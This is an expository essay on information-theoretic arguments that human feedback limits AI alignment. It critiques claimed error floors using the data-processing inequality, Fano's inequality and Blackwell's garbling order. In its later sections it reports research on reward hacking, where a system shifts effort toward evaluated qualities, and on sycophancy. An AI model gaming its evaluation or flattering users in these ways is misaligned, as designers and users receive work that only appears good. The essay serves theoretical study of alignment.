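# Information-theoretic impossibility arguments about AI alignment and the independence assumptions behind them

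## The data-processing inequality and what it assumes

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want of them. Developers convey much of what they want by having people rate a system's answers, correct them, or pick the better of two. Some researchers argue that a model trained on these judgments cannot contain more information about what is good than the judgments convey, because processing a signal cannot add information about its source. By this argument, if the judges are hurried, biased or lack the expertise, the model will be limited too, and making it larger or training it further will not change that.

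The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, an undisputed theorem of information theory. The theorem has a premise about what other information the learner has, and this premise is easy to accept without noticing.

Large language models, which power today's chatbots, are usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The pessimistic argument concerns the human judgments, and it often tacitly assumes that the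 model had learned nothing before it was trained on them.

T is the target, or whatever the learner is meant to get right, such as the correct answer to a question or what people value. S is the feedback, the labels, ratings or comparisons it learns from. The feedback channel is the process that turns T into S, usually a human judge. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) uses this setup, with "what humans truly want" as the target. It models the person giving feedback as a two-stage communication channel of finite capacity, through which information about values has to pass.

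Real channels probably lose a lot of information. A judge who sees only part of a situation cannot give feedback that depends on the rest, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a shortage of time, attention or care can have the same effect. The reward model then learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and the language model can exploit the difference. The paper counts partial observation among the tractable problems, though, so it does not treat this loss as proof that alignment is impossible.

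### Measuring information about the target

The entropy of T, written H(T), measures uncertainty about it in bits:

H(T) = Σ p(t) log2(1/p(t)),

where the sum runs over the possible values t and p(t) is the probability of each. A yes-or-no answer with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit; a target with 1,024 equally likely values has 10. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain, entropy is also, to within one bit, the average length of the most economical binary code for the outcome.

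The conditional entropy H(T|S) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, after one has seen S. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S).

Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when T and S are independent. It measures how much S reduces uncertainty about T on average, so a particular value of S can still increase uncertainty. Suppose the answer to some question is almost always yes, but a rare warning signal makes yes and no equally likely. Anyone who receives the warning becomes less certain, even though the signal as a whole, which is mostly silence, carries positive information.

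All of these quantities presuppose a probability distribution over targets. This is unproblematic when the targets are labels on a stream of exam questions. But people's values are not repeated random draws, so the distribution has to represent somebody's uncertainty about them, and the number of bits depends on whose uncertainty it is. Grünwald and Vitányi quote an early statement of this worry by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who found the probabilistic definition of information convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but unclear for the information in a novel.

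Two variables T and L are conditionally independent given S, written I(T;L|S) = 0, if learning L doesn't change the probabilities of T once S is known. For example, a reader may learn a lot about an author's opinions (T) from a photocopy of a letter (L), but will learn nothing more from it if they already have the original (S).

### The proof

Let L be the learner after training, or anything it produces. The data-processing inequality applies to a chain T → S → L, in which the target shapes the feedback and the feedback shapes the learner. It states that

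I(T;L) ≤ I(T;S).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information that S and L jointly carry about T is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. One can split the total in either order:

I(T;S,L) = I(T;S) + I(T;L|S)

I(T;S,L) = I(T;L) + I(T;S|L)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

I(T;L) = I(T;S) + I(T;L|S) − I(T;S|L).

The equation holds for any three random variables. **The inequality also assumes that the learner is independent of T given S.** This makes the middle term, I(T;L|S), zero. The last term is subtracted and cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The two sides are equal when training preserves all the information that the feedback carries about the target.

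*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) proves the same result slightly differently, using entropies, and it also uses conditional independence in a single line. Without that assumption, the middle term, I(T;L|S), stays in the equation. This term measures the information the learner has about the target that the feedback did not supply. If it is larger than I(T;S|L), the learner has more information about T than the feedback contained.

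The premise allows a learner of any size, running for any length of time, to use random numbers that are independent of T. It rules out any other route from the target to the learner. Scarlett and Cevher also state the inequality for an estimator that sees both X and Y, where the limit becomes I(T;X,Y). The right-hand side must therefore count everything that reaches the learner and bears on the target, including side information such as pretraining data.

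Grünwald and Vitányi give a related result for individual strings of symbols, without using probabilities. They measure the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program q turns string x into string z, then z can contain more information about a third string y than x does, but the gain is at most roughly the length of the shortest version of q. This allowance makes sense because a long program can have facts about y written into it, and a pretrained language model is in effect a very long program.

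### Garbling

A signal that carries more bits about a question can be less useful for a particular decision. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, A to D. One informant reveals whether the answer is in the pair A and B, which provides 1 bit, and another reveals only whether the answer is A, which provides 0.81 bits. Someone who has to decide whether the answer is A will be wrong a quarter of the time with the first report, the same as with no report, but never with the second. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that the information measured by mutual information differs from the information needed for decisions.

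The statistician David Blackwell studied the comparison that decisions do need. Call S′ a garbling of S if one can produce S′ from S by adding noise or merging values, without looking at the target again. Formally, there must be a fixed table of probabilities Q(s′|s), the same for every value of the target, such that

P(s′|t) = Σ Q(s′|s) P(s|t),

with the sum running over the values s of S. Suppose a label on a yes-or-no question is wrong 40% of the time. Flipping it again at random in a quarter of cases produces a label that is wrong 45% of the time, so the 45% label is a garbling of the 40% label. No amount of further random flipping leads back.

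Blackwell's theorem is that S is at least as useful as S′ for every decision problem, whatever the available actions, losses and prior beliefs, exactly when S′ is a garbling of S. If S′ is a garbling of S, anyone who holds S can add the noise privately and then do whatever a holder of S′ would have done. For the converse, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric argument. Every way of acting on S yields a pattern of probabilities, one for each action in each state of the world, and these patterns form a convex set. If S′ is not a garbling of S, the pattern produced by reporting S′ unchanged lies outside that set, so a flat surface separates the two. Using the coefficients of that surface as payoffs gives a decision problem in which S′ does strictly better than S.

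In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original signal, and proved the converse for targets with two possible values. He wrote that it was not known whether the converse held in general. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with the general equivalence for signals with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to signals with infinitely many outcomes.

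Blackwell's ordering goes further than the data-processing inequality in one respect, as *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) notes. If the feedback S is the learner's only contact with the target, then L is a garbling of S, and nobody facing any decision can do better with L than with an ideal use of S, ignoring the computation that use would take. But this result still assumes conditional independence. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) shows that Blackwell's ordering is itself a statement of conditional independence, since S′ is a garbling of S when the two can be paired so that S′ depends on the target only through S.

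The ordering is also partial. Neither informant in the four-answer example is a garbling of the other, and Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, note that the ordering cannot rank every pair of forecasters, even when both are perfectly calibrated, so that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. The theorem guarantees that a garbling never helps, but for many objectives it does no harm. For example, somebody who only needs to know whether the answer is A loses nothing by being unable to tell B from C. Applications to AI sometimes overstate the theorem, as when Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, writes that an AI whose world model is a garbling of reality will decide suboptimally for any objective.

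### From bits to errors

To turn a shortage of information into a rate of mistakes, one needs Fano's inequality. If there are M equally likely targets and the learner guesses one of them, then

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log2 M,

where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the target and the guess. Under the premise of the data-processing inequality one can replace it with I(T;S), and the bound then applies to every learning method at once.

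To find the true target T from the guess, one can first ask whether the guess was right, and the answer gives at most 1 bit. Uncertainty remains only if the guess was wrong, and it is then at most log2(M − 1) bits. So if the learner is rarely wrong, the guess leaves little uncertainty about T and must carry nearly all of the original log2 M bits.

With 1,024 candidate targets and feedback that carries 4 bits, the learner errs at least half the time. Scarlett and Cevher analyze yes-or-no observations, which carry at most 1 bit each. Picking the right one of about a million candidates (2 to the power 20) with at most a 10% chance of error takes at least 17 observations, even if all of them are accurate. If approximate answers are acceptable and each guess counts as close enough to as many as 1,024 candidates, the minimum from the same formula falls to 8.

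Treating the candidates as equally likely assumes something about what the learner knows in advance. Xie's lecture notes for a course at Duke University give a version of the bound with H(T) in place of log2 M in the numerator, so the error is at least (H(T) − I − 1) / log2 M. The more a learner can favour some candidates before receiving any feedback, the lower this bound is.

### One noisy label

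For a question with only two possible answers, the simple form of Fano's inequality is empty, since it puts the error above a number that is zero or negative. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the sharper version for this case. Write h(e) for the entropy of an event with probability e. With balanced answers, a guess that is wrong with probability e must satisfy

1 − h(e) ≤ I.

A yes-or-no question has even odds of either answer, and a labeller gets it wrong 40% of the time, at random. Before the label arrives, the uncertainty, or entropy, of the true answer is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 60 to 40 and the entropy is 0.971 bits. The label therefore carries 1 − 0.971, or about 0.029 bits, of information about the true answer.

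A label that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits, but it reduces the error from 50% to 40%. Near even odds, information grows with the square of the advantage over guessing, so a small amount of information can produce a noticeable gain in accuracy. A label that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits, about eighteen times as much.

Someone who has only this one label cannot get an error rate below 40%, however they process the label. Putting I = 0.029 into the inequality gives this bound, and copying the label achieves it.

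Information can add up over many labels. If the labeller's mistakes are independent, the total is at most the sum of the information in each label. Finding the right one among a million candidates with 90% reliability needs 17 bits, so it takes at least 586 yes-or-no labels of this quality.

The 40% limit holds because the guesser's only information about the answer comes from the label. A learner that has read a textbook on the subject before seeing the label has another source of information, so I(T;L|S) need not be zero, and the 0.029 bits in the label do not alone determine its error rate.

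## Theorems that say human feedback leaves a permanent error

Someone whose only information is one unreliable label cannot do better than that label. Some recent papers make the much stronger claim that a system trained on human feedback keeps a minimum amount of error however many labels it receives. If this were true of human feedback in general, developers could not reduce error below that minimum by collecting more ratings or training larger models.

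*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes the broadest version of this claim. Human feedback rarely preserves all the information about the target, and the paper argues that any such loss keeps the error of every learner that relies mainly on the feedback above a positive minimum. It supports this with one general theorem and six specialized ones, each from a different branch of theory.

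### The general theorem and its assumptions

Each training example pairs a question X with a person's feedback S. The correct answer is T = f*(X), where f* is the rule the learner is meant to learn. The learner is given X and S but never T, and it picks the candidate rule that best fits the feedback. A rule f has average error R_H(f) against the feedback and R*(f) against the correct answers.

Assumption 1 is that all the information the learner gets about the correct answers during training comes through the feedback. This is the premise of the data-processing inequality again, and it is doubtful for a language model that has already been trained on much of the internet. Rodriguez Dominguez counts curated text as human supervision too, but that greatly increases the information the "feedback" contains. The proof of the general theorem never uses Assumption 1, so the theorem can't be a consequence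 of lost information.

Assumption 2 is that, with enough data, training finds a rule with the lowest possible R_H. This gives the learner unlimited labels and perfect optimization, which is why the resulting error floor looks permanent. But it also makes the learner copy its labellers. Suppose a labeller gets every yes-or-no question wrong. The learner in Assumption 2 would also be wrong every time. Yet each label carries a full bit of information about the correct answer, and anyone who knew the labeller was always wrong could reverse the labels and make no mistakes.

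Assumption 3 is that the rules that fit the feedback best are worse than the best available rule, by at least some positive amount:

γ = inf [R*(f) − R*(best rule)] > 0,

where f ranges over the rules that minimize R_H. Theorem 1 then concludes that the learner's error eventually exceeds that of the best rule by at least γ. **Assumption 3 already contains this conclusion.** Assumption 2 takes the learner to the rules that fit the feedback best, and Assumption 3 stipulates that those rules fall short by γ. The rest of the proof only checks that the limits behave properly.

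How much information the labels lose does not determine whether Assumption 3 holds, which makes the theorem less useful. The labeller who is always wrong loses no information, yet the learner that copies those labels has the worst possible error. Labels that are wrong at random 40% of the time lose 97% of the information about a balanced yes-or-no answer, but they need not leave an error floor, as an example below shows.

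The paper's own breakdown of human error supports the same conclusion. For numerical targets, it treats feedback as the correct answer plus random noise, a systematic distortion of preference, and a loss of detail from putting judgments into words. If the learner minimizes squared error, the best-fitting rule gives the average feedback for each question. Random noise averages to zero, so only the other two parts can move the rule away from the truth. Rodriguez Dominguez calls this breakdown heuristic but still lists annotation noise as one of the three components of the error floor.

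Two of the specialized theorems repeat the pattern of the general one. Theorem 2 represents the truth and the human version of it as mathematical operators, assumes that the learner converges to the human operator, and concludes that the learner stays as far from the truth as the human operator is. It then uses a Lipschitz condition to turn this distance into error, but that condition gives only an upper bound on the error a given distance can cause, and the argument needs a lower bound. Theorem 3 uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a learner's error on new data by its error on the training data plus a penalty for how far training has moved it from its starting assumptions. It also assumes that every rule that fits the feedback best is worse than the best rule by a positive amount.

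### Leaving the question out of the chain

Theorem 4, the information-theoretic one, looks more like a real derivation. It sets up the chain T → S → L, where L is the trained learner, and applies the data-processing inequality to get I(T;L) ≤ I(T;S). It then uses the rate-distortion function R(D), the fewest bits about T needed to reproduce it with average error D. The argument is that if the feedback carries fewer than R(D) bits, the learner's average error must exceed D.

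For a balanced yes-or-no question whose labels are wrong 40% of the time, Theorem 4 therefore gives a minimum error rate of 40%, the same as that of a single label.

But the chain leaves out the question X, which the learner also sees. Since T = f*(X), a learner that has acquired the rule can answer a new question by applying the rule to it, so L need not already contain anything about that particular answer. If f* is fixed and the questions are independent draws, L is independent of the answer to any question outside its training set, so I(T;L) = 0. The proof requires I(T;L) to be at least R(D), which would then mean that no learner could do better than blind guessing on new questions, even after training on perfect labels.

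A simple learning problem shows what goes wrong. Each question is a number between 0 and 1, chosen uniformly, and the correct answer is yes if the number is above 0.5. The learner knows there is a cut-off but not where it is. A labeller answers each question and is wrong at random 40% of the time.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a formula, due to Angluin and Laird, for how often any candidate rule will disagree with such labels. If the labels are wrong with probability η, then

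rate of disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate.

The correct cut-off disagrees with 40% of the labels. A cut-off at 0.6, which gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions, disagrees with 42%, and a cut-off at 0.9 disagrees with 48%. As long as η is below one half, noise shrinks the differences between the rules' rates of disagreement but doesn't change their order. With enough labels, the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. That rule's rate of disagreement is η, so the learner also finds out how often the labeller is wrong.

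Diochnos also proves that a learner choosing among H candidate rules, one of them correct, needs no more than

2 ln(2H/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

labels to get its true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidate cut-offs, about 212,000 labels suffice for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. This is 25 times as many as the same formula gives for labels without noise. So the noise makes learning more expensive, but the learner ends up far below the 40% floor in Theorem 4.

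This also works when the errors are not purely random. Diochnos considers an adversary who gets a chance to falsify each label with probability η and decides each time whether to take it, based on everything that has happened so far. Counting disagreements needs no more labels against this adversary than against random errors. The method depends on the labels being right more often than wrong for every kind of question. If labellers are usually wrong about some kind of question, a learner that fits their labels will learn the mistake, and Assumption 3 then describes a real problem.

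The correct chain for this example runs from the rule f* to the whole set of questions and labels, then to L. The data-processing inequality holds for this chain, but the information on the inequality's right-hand side can grow with every label.

Theorem 5 instead supposes that, for some questions, two different correct answers would draw each kind of feedback with exactly the same probabilities. Neither more labels nor seeing the question can then distinguish the two. *NL-PAC* (2026) proves an error floor of D/2, for any amount of data, when two targets disagree on a share D of cases. Theorem 6 states a similar idea in the language of category theory. Both theorems require identical feedback, a much stronger condition than noise. In the threshold problem, 60% of labels are yes when the correct answer is yes and 40% are yes when it is no, so the feedback is noisy but not identical.

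### When biased ratings do no harm

The last of the specialized theorems concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let π be a policy, meaning a model's way of choosing answers, and let U*(π) be its true value. People's approval of the policy is

U_H(π) = U*(π) + B(π),

where B is their bias. Theorem 7 claims that if B is not the same for every policy, and under some mild technical conditions, the policy people approve of most is strictly worse than the best one.

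Even if the bias in human ratings varies between answers, a model that maximizes approval can still choose the best policy, because the bias may favour that policy. Suppose a question has two possible answers with true values of 1 and 0, and people rate them 1.5 and 0. The bias is 0.5 for the first answer and 0 for the second, but the model always gives the better answer. A bias towards the worse answer can also be harmless if it is too small to change which answer is rated higher, as when people rate the two answers 1 and 0.4.

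The proof assumes that the most approved policy is also truly the best, and is meant to show that B must then be constant. It first compares the most approved policy with an equally good one. Their true values cancel, which leaves a statement about bias. The proof then repeats the comparison "for arbitrary π". But an arbitrary policy usually has a lower true value, so the true values don't cancel and nothing follows about its bias.

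Rater bias can do harm, particularly when a model can shift its behaviour gradually. If the best answer to a question is 200 words long, and raters like each extra word slightly more than they should, the most approved answer will be a little longer than 200 words. Whether the most approved answer differs from the best one depends on the direction of the bias and how large it is compared with real differences in quality.

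### The experiments with auxiliary signals

Rodriguez Dominguez recognizes that the error floor can disappear when the learner has another source of information, such as running a program or looking up a fact. Many of the paper's experiments compare a score based only on human preferences with a hybrid score that adds such a source.

In the first experiment, three small language models (BERT-tiny, DistilRoBERTa and RoBERTa-base) learned from 1,000 training pairs to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Trained only on human preferences, they picked the preferred answer in 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the test pairs. The best hybrids, which also used the probability that another small model, TinyLlama, assigned to each answer, picked it in 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%.

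These accuracies are all below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and reversing every choice of the weakest model would have given about 0.60. Something other than an information limit must be involved, because a lack of information can reduce a learner's accuracy to chance but not systematically below it. When 40% of the training labels were flipped, accuracy fell from 0.399 to 0.389 for BERT-tiny and from 0.431 to 0.394 for DistilRoBERTa, the two models for which the paper reports this effect. Flipping labels should instead have weakened whatever the models learned from them and moved their accuracy towards 0.5.

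More training data raised the human-only accuracy of RoBERTa-base from 0.349 at 2,000 pairs to 0.457 at 16,000, and it was still rising at the end. At 8,000 pairs, all three human-only models did slightly better than their hybrid counterparts. The test pairs also consist of human preferences, so even a sound version of this experiment could not measure the gap between what people approve of and what is right.

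A second experiment used artificial data with a known reward. Accuracy stayed between 0.493 and 0.513 whatever the mix of signals, but the error in the learned reward increased steeply as the human signal received more weight.

The clearest result comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model produced a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, and the score was used to tell them apart. The added signal was 1 if a solution's final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. Accuracy was 0.696 with human-only scoring, 0.983 with equal weight on both signals, and 1.000 with the added signal alone. The perfect accuracy follows from the design, because the added signal identifies the correct solution. The 0.696 figure comes from one scoring model on one set of problems, and the experiment doesn't test whether more or better human feedback would have raised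 it.

The contrast was similar on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Human-only scoring reached 0.481, while a signal that recorded whether each program passed its tests reached 1.000. The "human" score came from a model that had learned to judge style, so there was little reason to expect it to detect working programs. Combining the two signals gave 0.481 again, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to how the scores were rescaled before being added.

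### A new target for every response

In the two-stage channel of *The Alignment Bottleneck*, what the person truly wants, T, leads to a judgment J in their mind, and they express that judgment as feedback S:

T → J → S, given a context X.

The context is whatever the person is asked to judge. Limited mental resources constrain the first step, and the available means of expression constrain the second. By the data-processing inequality, S carries no more information about T than the step with the lower capacity can transmit. This limit, C, is the largest number of bits about T that one response can convey, averaged over contexts.

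The paper then imagines that T is one of M possibilities, far enough apart that acting on the wrong one is costly. If a right choice costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, its floor is Fano's inequality with C in place of the mutual information:

average loss ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log2 M,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With 1,024 possible targets and 0.5 bits per response, the floor is 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. The size of the training set appears nowhere in the formula, and the paper concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the loss below the floor.

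The calculation requires the 1,024 targets to be equally likely even after one has seen the context, but context usually narrows the possibilities. Somebody who asks for a French translation, for example, probably wants French, and this is clear without a rating. If the context reduces the uncertainty about T from 10 bits to 4, the version of Fano's inequality that starts from the actual uncertainty gives a floor of (4 − 0.5 − 1)/10 = 0.25. The paper notes that capacity may not dominate its upper bound on error when the context carries a lot of information about the target, and it restricts its claims about both bounds to cases where this information is moderate.

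The calculation also gives the decision-maker only the context and one piece of feedback about the current item before it must act. A larger training set can't lower the error floor because the calculation doesn't include a training set.

Suppose instead that the decision-maker receives 40 responses about the same target, and that the person's mistakes in them are independent. Together the responses can then carry up to 20 bits. The formula becomes 1 − 21/10, which is negative, so it no longer rules out any level of accuracy. This is already the case at 18 responses, where the formula reaches zero.

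A learner can succeed when the bound is empty, though an empty bound does not prove that it will. For example, the 1,024 targets can be numbered in binary with ten digits each, and the person can be asked whether a particular digit is 1. If the person answers wrongly 11% of the time, each response carries 0.5 bits. Asking about each digit nine times and taking the majority answer uses 90 responses and identifies the target with less than a 2% chance of error.

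One could reply that training examples are not repeated responses about the same thing. *The Alignment Bottleneck* takes this view, since it gives every example its own target, drawn independently of the others. This assumption is what makes the size of the training set irrelevant. If the targets are independent, then

I(T_new; past examples | X_new) = 0,

and a million responses about other items tell the learner nothing about the current one. With 0.5 bits about each item, and targets that remain equally likely given the context, the floor of 0.85 is then correct for every item.

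**So the error floor depends on whether the items are related.** Telephone numbers are unrelated, so knowing a thousand people's numbers doesn't help a learner with the next person's. If the feedback on each number is poor and the learner has no directory, its answers will be poor too. But a preference for short answers shows up in many different comparisons, and the rules of multiplication are the same for every pair of numbers. In the threshold problem, a single cut-off determines all the answers, so labels on other numbers help with a new one. The 40% floor would have held if a separate coin toss had decided each number's answer.

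Most of what people want from AI systems probably lies between these cases. A person's ratings may reflect both general standards of honesty and clarity and facts about their circumstances that matter only once. More examples help a system learn the general standards, so the argument for an error floor applies only to the rest.

The same assumption weakens the paper's upper bound on error. This comes from PAC-Bayes theory, and it adds to the training error an allowance for unseen data:

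√[(K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

Here m is the number of examples, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The paper caps the part of K that reflects information about the targets at m times the sum of the capacity and the information in the context. Since this cap grows in proportion to m, the allowance doesn't shrink to zero with more data. With 0.5 bits per response and no information in the context, it never falls below about 0.42. A channel with higher capacity makes the allowance larger, because the model can learn more from each example.

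However, if all the examples concern one target among 1,024, the model can learn at most 10 bits about it, however large the training set is, so this part of the allowance goes to zero when divided by m as m grows. The paper also cautions that its upper and lower bounds apply to the same error only when the data come from the same artificial set of targets and the loss functions match.

Another part of the analysis does not need independent targets. The information a model absorbs from its training data splits exactly into information about what people want and information about the peculiarities of the data and the people who produced them. Once a model has extracted most of the first kind, most of what is left for further training to fit is the second kind. *The Alignment Bottleneck* uses this to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear.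 This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish a minimum error.

### What a single score can teach

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that permanent error comes from evaluating too few aspects of a system's work. Reward hacking means getting high scores without doing what the designers intended. Their model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

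In the model, a piece of work has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and its value to the designer is the weighted sum

W = w1q1 + w2q2 + … + wNqN.

The AI system divides a limited budget of effort among these qualities, with diminishing returns. An evaluation covers only K of them. The system's objective gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the designer's objective. A covered quality therefore has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the evaluation's reward for it and w is its weight in the designer's objective. An uncovered quality has an effective weight of only (1 − λ)w.

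Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort put into it, and the evaluation covers only accuracy. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. The system puts 80% of its effort into accuracy instead of the 50% the designer would want, and the work loses about 5% of its possible value. Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind always occurs in their model.

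The result depends on uncovered qualities earning no reward. The paper introduces its second axiom as a much weaker condition, requiring only that the evaluation produce fewer than N numbers, however it computes them. But one number can depend on every quality. If the score is W itself, it rewards accuracy and clarity exactly as the designer would, so the system splits its effort evenly and nothing is lost. This evaluation satisfies the axiom as stated, since it produces one number for two qualities, but the formula for the effective weights excludes it.

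Wang and Huang consider a similar objection, that a reward model could judge a whole piece of work at once. They answer that a single score gives the system "exactly one dimension of feedback", however the reward model computes it. The system can then improve its work only in the direction that raises the score, and all other directions remain uncontrolled. But the designer's own objective, W, is also a single number. In this model it increases in one direction, and changes at right angles to that direction make no difference to the designer. A single score is therefore enough if it increases in the same direction as W.

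They also claim that, by the data-processing inequality, K numbers carry at most on the order of K bits about the qualities. The inequality implies only that the score can't carry more information about the qualities than whatever the evaluator examined, regardless of how many numbers the evaluator reports. A rating from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, and a number with six decimal places can carry about 20. One could even combine two ratings into a single number by alternating their digits, and anyone who knew the method could recover both.

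A learner also receives many scores for different outputs. Suppose each score is a weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and brevity, with weights the learner doesn't know. If an answer that is only accurate scores 5, one that is accurate and clear scores 8, and one that has all three qualities scores 9, the weights must be 5, 3 and 1. The learner can work out all three weights from single-number scores because the outputs have different combinations of qualities.

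Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a general result of this kind for a setting where the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the learner has access to correct rewards. If the training prompts are numerous and varied enough, then with high probability the true weights are the only solution in a bounded region that training can settle on. The number of prompts sufficient for this grows roughly in proportion to d. Exact recovery is impossible if the features do not vary in every direction, but under a weaker condition on coverage, the shortfall in the model's performance still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts.

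Comparisons can also be used to estimate the reward, although each one gives at most one bit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that people choose between two answers at random but are more likely to pick the one with the higher reward, and increasingly so as the difference grows. From n such choices, a standard statistical method estimates the d weights with an error that shrinks like √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the error.

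This guarantee covers only the directions in which the compared answers differ. If they never differ in brevity, the weight on brevity remains unknown. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a model that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has, because it relies on estimates for answers that the data hardly cover. A more cautious method, which lowers the estimated reward of such answers, does approach the best possible performance.

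Both results assume that the scores or choices reflect the designer's true objective. When people can't detect some quality, their scores don't depend on it, and more scores of the same kind won't reveal its weight in that objective. The model in Wang and Huang is best suited to this situation, though it also applies to qualities that a score covers but weighs wrongly. If raters have trouble telling a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, their scores may give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the system will put too much effort into it. Either problem can occur however many numbers the evaluator reports.

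The paper's prediction about AI agents that use tools also relies on the claim about single scores. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and so do many pairs of tools. If every pair matters, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and a hundred bring at least 5,050. Wang and Huang assume that evaluating each quality takes some resources, and that the total resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The share of qualities evaluated then falls towards zero as tools are added. But one test of the final result, such as whether a program works, can reflect many of these interactions at once. The paper excludes such tests only by counting a single score as a single quality.

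Wang and Huang infer from the falling coverage that reward hacking becomes worse without bound, and cite their earlier theorem in support. That theorem shows only that there is some loss, and in their model the loss can shrink as coverage falls. In the square-root example with many equally important qualities and the same reward, r = 1, for each covered one, the loss is about 5% of the possible value when half of the qualities are covered and about 0.5% when 1% are covered. It shrinks because the system gives nearly all qualities the same effective weight and so divides its effort almost as the designer would. If the total reward instead stays the same and is concentrated on fewer qualities, the loss grows from about 11% with half covered to 80% with 1% covered. The axioms do not determine which of these happens.

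## How pretraining and inductive bias enter the bound

By the time people start to rate its answers, a language model has already processed a large part of the internet. The data-processing inequality still applies to such a model, but the right-hand side has to include this side information, P, as well as the feedback. If the target T affects the trained learner L only through S and P, then

I(T;L) ≤ I(T;S,P) = I(T;P) + I(T;S|P).

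The term I(T;P) is the information about the target in the pretraining data, and I(T;S|P) is what the feedback adds to it.

The total also equals I(T;S) + I(T;P|S). The feedback-only limit, I(T;L) ≤ I(T;S), follows if I(T;P|S) = 0, meaning that pretraining provides no information about the target beyond what the feedback provides. This holds if, for example, P is independent of the pair (T, S).

It is not enough for P to be independent of T, because P can still give information about T when combined with other evidence. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and the labeller is equally likely to always tell the truth or always lie. The label alone gives no information about the answer, and neither does knowing whether the labeller lies, but together they determine it. Pretraining may help in a similar way by teaching a model the language in which people write their corrections.

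Rodriguez Dominguez applies the same chain rule to a mixture of human feedback, auxiliary signals and model-generated signals, and asserts that the model-generated signals "do not introduce fundamentally new information" about the target. This requires the model's term in the paper's equation to be zero or close to it. A term that small would be surprising if a layperson were rating medical answers and the model had learned from medical textbooks.

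### Three bits of feedback about 1,024 targets

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely targets, each labeled with a ten-digit binary number, and the feedback reveals the last three digits without error. This leaves 128 candidates, so a learner with no other information picks the right one 0.8% of the time. The table shows how that rate changes if the learner also has seven digits from pretraining and assumes they are correct.

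| Digits from pretraining | I(T;P) in bits | I(T;S\|P) in bits | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0.8% |
| First seven, always correct | 7 | 3 | 100% |
| Last seven, always correct | 7 | 0 | 12.5% |
| First seven, correct half the time | 2.5 | 3 | 50% |
| First seven, never correct | 0.01 | 3 | 0% |

If pretraining has narrowed the candidates to eight targets that differ in their last three digits, the same three bits of feedback always identify the right one. If pretraining has instead revealed the last seven digits, eight candidates also remain, but the feedback repeats digits the learner already has, so the learner must guess among them.

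Pretraining can help even when it is unreliable. In the fourth row, the first seven digits are wrong half the time, and the learner still does 64 times as well as it would with feedback alone.

In the last row, pretraining has excluded the true target, so the learner always fails. The three digits of feedback don't expose the error, because exactly one of the learner's eight candidates fits them. More feedback could reveal a contradiction, but a learner that gives the true target a probability of exactly zero cannot raise that probability by updating on evidence. Side information can therefore make a learner perform worse than it would with feedback alone. The inequality allows this because it only limits how well a learner can do.

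### How little some models need to be taught

Nobody can compute I(T;P) for a real language model, but researchers can measure how much they have to add to one before it performs a task well. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the information a model contains about a task as

C(task) − C(task | model).

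Here C(task) is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task, and C(task | model) is the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the model.

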